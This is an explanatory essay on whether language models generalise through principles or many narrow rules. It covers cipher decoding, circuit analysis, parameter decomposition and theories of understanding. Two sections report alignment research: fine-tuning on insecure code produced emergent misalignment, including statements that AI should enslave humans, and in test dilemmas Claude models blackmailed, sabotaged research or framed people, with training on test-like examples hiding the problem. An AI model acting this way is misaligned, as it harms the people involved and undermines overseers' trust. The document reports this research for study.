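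This is weaker evidence for a common core than it looks. Wang and colleagues usually recorded the gate's choices only at the last token of the question, which may be the same punctuation or instruction in every subject. They also didn't switch off other experts for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the damage was specific to the committee. And when they reduced the number of experts used per token in one model, OLMoE, from eight to six, only 39% of the committee's members remained. OLMoE's developers had earlier counted the gate's choices over whole texts and found that some experts specialised, for instance in computer code or scientific papers. Both findings could be right if grammar and question formats use common experts while subject matter uses specialised ones.

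### One task with several kinds of rule

Skills of different scope can combine in one answer, as in decoding a shift cipher. This cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and you decode it by moving each letter three places back. The same procedure works for any shift, but some shifts are far more common online than others, such as 13, which forums often use to hide spoilers and puzzle answers.

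*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that language models decode shift ciphers more accurately when the shift is a common one and when the answer is likely text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable. A person who follows the procedure exactly would do equally well on both.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) then tested all 25 shifts on seven-letter words. GPT-4 got nothing right for most shifts when it had to answer at once, but averaged 32% when it wrote out the decoding letter by letter. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew, but rose again between 20 and 25, probably because you can undo a shift of 25 by moving each letter one place forward, which is much easier than moving it 25 places back.

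You would expect this pattern from a general procedure with a small chance of error at every step. Suppose a model moves a letter by one place correctly 99% of the time. A seven-letter word with a shift of 3 takes 21 such moves, so the model decodes it correctly 0.99²¹ ≈ 81% of the time. A shift of 12 takes 84 moves, which lowers accuracy to 43%. A shift of 25 takes only seven moves, because each letter can move one place in the other direction, so accuracy rises to 93%.

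A shift of 13 should be the hardest, with a predicted accuracy of 40%, because it takes 13 moves in either direction. Instead, accuracy jumped at 13, which suggests that GPT-4 had memorised which letters correspond under that shift. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns. GPT-4's accuracy also ranged from 26% for nonsense words to 70% for common ones. The preference for likely text has the widest scope, since it applies to everything a language model writes, but it causes mistakes in this task.

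GPT-4 did almost perfectly on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it had a reliable procedure for shifting but couldn't apply it equally well to letters. Similarly, Llama-3.1-8B adds months correctly but then fails to turn the total back into a month.

Newer models do better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length. When the answer was likely, o1 decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well. When the answer was less likely, it did better on 13. Its accuracy ranged from 47% to 92% depending on how probable the answer was. It also wrote much more reasoning for the rarer shift. So training in reasoning made the general procedure much stronger without removing the narrower influences.

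*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method of writing better instructions for a model by first working out a strategy for the whole task. The method helped most on uncommon shifts, as you would expect if the model already has a shortcut for the common ones. Even with the method, GPT-4o often mixed up the positions of "s" and "t" in the alphabet when the shift was 10. All these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. A model that can run programs can also write a few lines of code to decode any shift exactly.

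### Does practice carry over in people?

Psychologists have studied the same question by training people on one task and testing them on another. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of paper shapes. People improved on the shapes they practised with, but much less on shapes of a different size or kind. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two tasks have identical elements. Llama-3.1-8B has such elements, since it uses the same 28 neurons for both sums and months.

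The theory is hard to test in people because it doesn't specify what counts as an element. If an element can be a general rule, training could carry over widely. Richard Nisbett and colleagues argued that it does. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, which says that small samples are less reliable than large ones. The law can explain why a restaurant where you had a superb first meal is often disappointing the second time, since one meal is a small sample and its excellence probably owed something to luck.

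Learning the rule in abstract form improved people's reasoning about everyday problems, as did seeing only worked examples, and doing both helped most. Examples of one type of problem helped people with other types about as much as with that type. In a later study by Fong and Nisbett, people tested after two weeks did better on the type of problem they had trained on than on the other type. But they still did better on the other type than people with no training, so they had retained some of the general rule.

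Attempts to improve thinking in general have been much less successful. In 2019 Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of memory exercises, chess, music and video games. Training improved performance on similar tasks, but the benefit for very different tasks was about zero once they allowed for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results.

These findings fit together if people carry over usable rules rather than a general improvement in thinking. The law of large numbers applies to meals, exams and football seasons, so someone who learns it can use it in all three. Chess practice mostly teaches you about chess positions. Schooling is a partial exception, since a 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year raises IQ scores by roughly one to five points. But school teaches many skills, and a general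 factor can rise because many separate abilities improve.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models sometimes generalise far more widely than anyone intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, written for users who hadn't asked for them. The examples never mentioned ethics. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

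They then changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The answers contained the same code, but the broad misbehaviour disappeared. So what the model learned from the code depended on what it implied about the writer's motives, and learning to write bad code was not enough by itself to make the model worse in every way.

An OpenAI team found part of the mechanism, a feature that is normally active in text by or about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same broad effect by training a model on bad medical advice. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The general change fitted the training examples with a smaller adjustment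 to the weights than the narrow one, much as a general procedure for modular addition can be more efficient than memorised answers.

This is strong evidence that some of what guides a model's behaviour applies very widely. But the model had already learned about villains from a great deal of text, so fine-tuning on a few thousand examples could have activated an existing general pattern, which is much easier than building a new one.

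### Teaching reasons instead of answers

If narrow training can make a model behave worse in general, perhaps suitable training can also improve its behavior in general. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where an AI working by itself could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

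The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the test, all showing the AI behaving well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new answers in which the AI more often explained its behaviour in terms of its values. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a person faced an ethical problem and the AI only gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the result of about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on examples like the test had improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits, so it mostly hid the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included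 such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on them.

The model could also learn from text with no examples of how to answer a user. In one experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

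The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasons, because the answers with explanations were probably also better in other ways. Another Anthropic experiment deals with this problem. Anthropic first trained two models on different documents explaining why an AI might prefer certain cheeses. One set based the preference on keeping things affordable, and the other on favouring American products. Both models then trained on identical examples of cheese preferences. Afterwards, each model applied the value from its own documents to other choices. As with the insecure code, the apparent reason for the behaviour determined how the training generalised.

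Even so, it is hard to train a model in a way that carries over to other situations. The advice data that Kutasov and colleagues used worked so well only after Claude had rewritten each answer to match the constitution more closely. Without that step, the trained model still misbehaved in 19% of cases, only slightly less than the 22% before training.

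## Can looking inside a network settle the question?

Researchers have found narrow rules in networks that play Othello, choose chess moves and add numbers. But you can break any computation into small local steps, so finding small rules proves little by itself. Sodium, who proposed that a bag of heuristics explains neural networks, admits this in *The Heuristics Hypothesis*. If the bag can be any size, the hypothesis is compatible with anything a future AI system might do.

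Sodium's defence is that people will be able to understand the heuristics, a claim that is easier to test. A commenter replied that logic gates are also easy to understand, but a computer made of them isn't. Sodium doubted that anyone would need to understand so many heuristics at once.

Commenters also suggested limits that would make the hypothesis possible to refute:

- Each rule depends on fewer than five rules below it and influences fewer than five above it.
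- It takes in and passes on at most 30 bits of information.
- You can understand it without referring to more than four other rules in the same layer.
- The network uses it in fewer than five different ways.

Sodium agreed that such limits would make the hypothesis stronger, but wanted more experiments before choosing any. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a rule. In the network that adds modulo 113, each answer's score combines the output of more than 400 neurons but only five circles, so the number of inputs depends on which we count. The limits also wouldn't settle this dispute, because a computer running a textbook algorithm could meet them too, since a typical logic gate has two inputs and passes on one bit.

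### An adding circuit made of local rules

A better test is whether a short description can generate the whole set of rules. Computer circuits for addition are a good example because we know the principle they follow.

Computers write numbers in binary, with columns worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and carry whenever a column reaches 2. You could add the columns one at a time from the right, but a faster circuit works out all the carries at once. For numbers up to 7, it needs six rules:

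| Rule | Condition | Carry into |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both numbers have a 1 in the ones column | twos |
| 2 | Both have a 1 in the twos column | fours |
| 3 | Both have a 1 in the ones, and at least one has a 1 in the twos | fours |
| 4 | Both have a 1 in the fours column | eights |
| 5 | Both have a 1 in the twos, and at least one has a 1 in the fours | eights |
| 6 | Both have a 1 in the ones, at least one has a 1 in the twos, and at least one has a 1 in the fours | eights |

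Each digit of the answer is 1 if its column contains an odd number of 1s, including any carry. In binary, 3 + 5 is 011 + 101. Rules 1, 3 and 6 apply, so a 1 is carried into each of the twos, fours and eights columns, and the answer is 1000, or 8.

If you didn't know what the circuit was for, you would see six separate checks. If you switched off rule 6, exactly four of the 64 possible sums would go wrong: 1 + 7, 3 + 5, 5 + 3 and 7 + 1 would give 0 instead of 8. You might well conclude that rule 6 was a special case for odd numbers that add up to 8.

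Yet one sentence generates all six rules: carry into a column if both numbers have a 1 in some column to its right, and each column in between has a 1 in at least one of the numbers. For numbers with 64 binary digits, the same sentence generates 2,080 rules.

Circuit complexity, a branch of computer science, has a formal version of this test. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so you need a series of circuits to handle every length. If you design each circuit separately, the series can contain answers that no program can compute, such as whether the n-th possible program ever stops. Computer scientists call a series uniform if a single program can generate all its circuits. A uniform series counts as an algorithm, even if the rules in any one circuit look unrelated.

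The patterns Othello-GPT uses to find legal moves would pass a similar test, and so would the remainder procedure for modular addition. But nobody has found a short statement that generates Othello-GPT's less exact rules about who owns each disc.

The test also has to exclude descriptions that generate the rules by repeating the training. In principle, you could recreate Othello-GPT exactly from its training program, the program that generated its games, and the random numbers both programs started from, which together are much shorter than a list of its 25 million weights. If that counted as a short description, almost every network trained this way would count as the product of one principle.

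### Applying the test to a network

Researchers could apply this test in four steps:

1. List the rules the network uses.
2. Find a short statement that generates most of the list, and note the exceptions.
3. Use the statement to predict what the network will do with inputs outside its training range.
4. Switch off parts of the network to check that it relies on the rules in the list.

The first step is hard because one rule may be spread over many neurons, and one neuron may take part in several rules. In the second step, the exceptions can cancel out the benefit of a short statement. Suppose a network has 1,000 rules that take 20 bits each to write down, or 20,000 bits in all. A 500-bit statement generates 900 of them correctly. Each exception takes 30 bits, 20 for the rule and 10 to identify the one it replaces, so the new description needs 500 + 100 × 30 = 3,500 bits. If the statement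 generated only 100 rules correctly, the description would need 27,500 bits, more than the original list.

Failing to find a short statement doesn't prove that none exists. The digits of π pass ordinary statistical tests for randomness, yet a short program can print as many of them as you like. No general method can find the shortest description of every list.

A network can also contain general knowledge but fail to use it in unfamiliar cases, so its predictions outside the training range can mislead. Vafa and colleagues' New York taxi model, for example, seemed to lack an accurate street map, but Queloz and Beckmann (2026) report in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that they and a colleague recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from the model's internal activity. The model's errors came from a later step. On detours and unusually long journeys, it represented its own position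 on the map too weakly, so noise could make a different junction active.

Ablation can confirm that a network uses a rule, but not that the rule follows from a principle. No part of the adding circuit contains the sentence about carries, so you can't remove it. Removing rule 6 has the same effect whether the designer derived it from that sentence or wrote it separately. Evidence for a principle has to come mostly from the second and third steps.

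### Splitting a network's weights into parts

Some researchers have tried to automate the first step by splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines mechanisms as the parts that give the shortest total description of what the network does with each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the parts add up to the original weights, that the network use as few of them as possible on any one input, and that each be simple. This early work dealt mostly with toy models.

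Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each grid of weights, W, into a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

V_c is the pattern that part c responds to, and U_c is what the part adds to the output when that pattern is present. For an input x, the part adds (V_c · x) U_c. Each part is therefore much like a rule, with a condition and a response.

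A second network gives every part an importance score g_c between 0 and 1 for each token. A score of 0 means that you should be able to weaken the part or switch it off without changing the model's answer. The training process looks for parts and scores that minimise:

L = β₁A + β₂S + β₃I + β₄F + β₅R

The β values set how much each term counts:

- A is how much the model's output changes when a search program picks the most damaging way to weaken or remove unimportant parts.
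- S is how much it changes when the choice is random.
- I adds up g_cᵖ over all the parts and averages the total over tokens, where p is a positive constant. It keeps the number of important parts low.
- F multiplies each g_cᵖ in that sum by log₂(1 + n_c), where n_c is the total of g_cᵖ for that part over a batch of tokens. It penalises parts that many tokens need.
- R is the size of any leftover weights that the parts don't account for.

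F encourages the method to separate unrelated jobs. A part that 200 tokens need with full importance contributes 200 × log₂ 201 ≈ 1,530 to F before averaging. Two parts that each serve 100 of those tokens contribute a total of 2 × 100 × log₂ 101 ≈ 1,332. A and S help counter any resulting bias towards narrow rules because they work against splitting up a general mechanism.

Someone could invent a separate part for every training input, one that gave the right output for that input and was rated unimportant for all the others. The network would then need only one part at a time, and any network would look like a table of memorised answers. A and S prevent this by also testing the model with unimportant parts left on in various combinations, which would make the invented parts interfere with one another and spoil the answers.

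Bushnaq and colleagues found that the model used about 10,000 parts in all, but an average of only 205 (2%) for each token. Many parts had a recognisable role. For example, two parts in an attention layer together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be".

These figures are weaker evidence for many rules than they seem, because the adding circuit for 64-digit binary numbers would give similar ones. When you add two random numbers, about 61 of its 2,080 carry rules apply, or 3%. The decomposition produces a list, and researchers still have to find out whether a short statement generates it. Bushnaq and colleagues make the related point that the shortest description of the weights in use isn't necessarily the shortest description of the computation.

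The list is also only approximate. When the researchers kept only the important parts, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. Searching for damaging ablations of the supposedly unimportant parts changed the output only moderately after 20 rounds but made it almost unrecognisable after 320, so some combinations of those parts matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete resistance to such searches, which can exploit random noise in unused parts, but they think much more resistance is possible.

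Another method estimates how widely a model uses its weights, without listing any rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, describes this work. Merullo and colleagues measured how sharply a model's average loss rises when its weights change slightly. Changing weights that many inputs use raises the average a lot, while changing rarely used ones hardly affects it. When they removed the rarely used weights, the model got worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason and to answer from a supplied text. This suggests that the widely used machinery is partly separate from stored facts, but it doesn't show how many mechanisms that machinery contains.

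### Why methods disagree

Simple rules are easier to find than complicated structures, so researchers would probably report more of them even if networks relied equally on both. Sodium calls this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

The size of the parts that researchers study also affects what they find. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They first treated each attention head and each whole MLP layer as one part. A typical example of a task shared 89% of its most important parts with the circuit for that task. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, since switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another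 task's.

When they treated individual neurons as the parts, they found almost the opposite. Circuits were specific to their tasks, but a typical example shared only 4% of its most important neurons with its task's circuit. So the same models seem to use either general machinery for everything or different rules for each case, depending on what you treat as the parts.

The figures above come from one method of measuring importance. A second method found a circuit for the same task, but only 23% of the parts in either method's circuit were in both. That is less than the 56% overlap the first method found between circuits for two different tasks.

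Averaging over examples can also mislead by merging several mechanisms into what looks like a single circuit, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). The paper instead groups similar examples before looking for circuits. In one case, a circuit for three-operand problems also worked for two-operand problems, but the two-operand circuit didn't work for three-operand problems.

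A circuit that does a task perfectly may not be the only one that can. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how the older model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They searched for a small set of connections that could give the right name with all the others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that were both right every time but shared only 96. They also found a circuit with three connections, and could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

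This is strong evidence that a circuit can do a task without being the mechanism the network uses for it, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally runs several independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and left everything else on, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the few connections the circuits share are disproportionately important, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is turned off.

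A mechanism found in one model may also be missing from others or take a different form. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) suggests comparing what mechanisms do, when they develop, where they are, how they connect to other parts and how the network's weights or activity represent them. Trott looked for attention heads that focus on the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, each trained from nine random starting points. These heads consistently appeared after about two billion tokens of training, but their positions varied much more. The study measured where the heads directed attention, not what the models used them for. Previous-token heads are simple and useful in almost any text, so we should expect less consistency across models for something as specific as Othello-GPT's rule about A4.

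### Does a patchwork of rules count as understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz argue that researchers have found more than correlation inside language models. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as the many ways to refer to the Golden Gate Bridge. It understands the state of the world if it represents facts or tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. It has principled understanding if it replaces separate facts with a procedure that generates them, as in modular addition.

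Beckmann and Queloz (2025) accept that models contain memorised text and crude shortcuts, which operate alongside better mechanisms and sometimes override them. For instance, researchers found a circuit that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but other parts of the model bias it towards rejecting valid arguments with absurd premises. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that such a mixture justifies less trust than a mind that tries to explain many things with a few principles.

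Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, also thinks that neural networks can understand things. On this account, a system understands something if its internal model captures real regularities and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. Freeborn argues that networks often meet this standard, but calls their understanding "fractured" because it is made up of many fragments that are each reliable in a limited area.

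This makes compression part of understanding, an idea with a long history in computer science. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) quotes the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's claim that "understanding is compression", but cautions that not every kind of compression counts. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the text it stores but doesn't help you predict a new text.

In their 2026 paper, Queloz and Beckmann object that "fractured" implies the loss of an earlier unity. They now think that a mixture of mechanisms can make a model more accurate and robust. They also warn against concluding that a model doesn't understand something just because it uses a heuristic. Claude's two partial methods for adding 36 and 59, for example, give the right answer only together. Under their new definition, a model understands what it is doing if its answer comes from mechanisms that suit the task,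 even if none of them would be enough alone.

This definition is a sensible way to decide when to trust an answer, but it doesn't settle whether intelligence rests on many rules or a few principles. A million rules could satisfy it if they were accurate and the model applied them reliably.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* criticises the practice of matching features and circuits to everyday psychological terms. It argues that the results are too fragile unless researchers also rigorously test how models behave in a range of realistic situations. This is a strong objection because circuits depend so much on the method used to find them.

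Behaviour alone can also mislead. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that reliably judged whether film reviews were positive, but did so partly from the actors' names. Changing an actor's name often reversed its judgement. They also describe how GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then ended a line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked, it said the two words don't rhyme. The model's behaviour revealed the mistake, but researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether it failed to apply the rule or something else overrode it.
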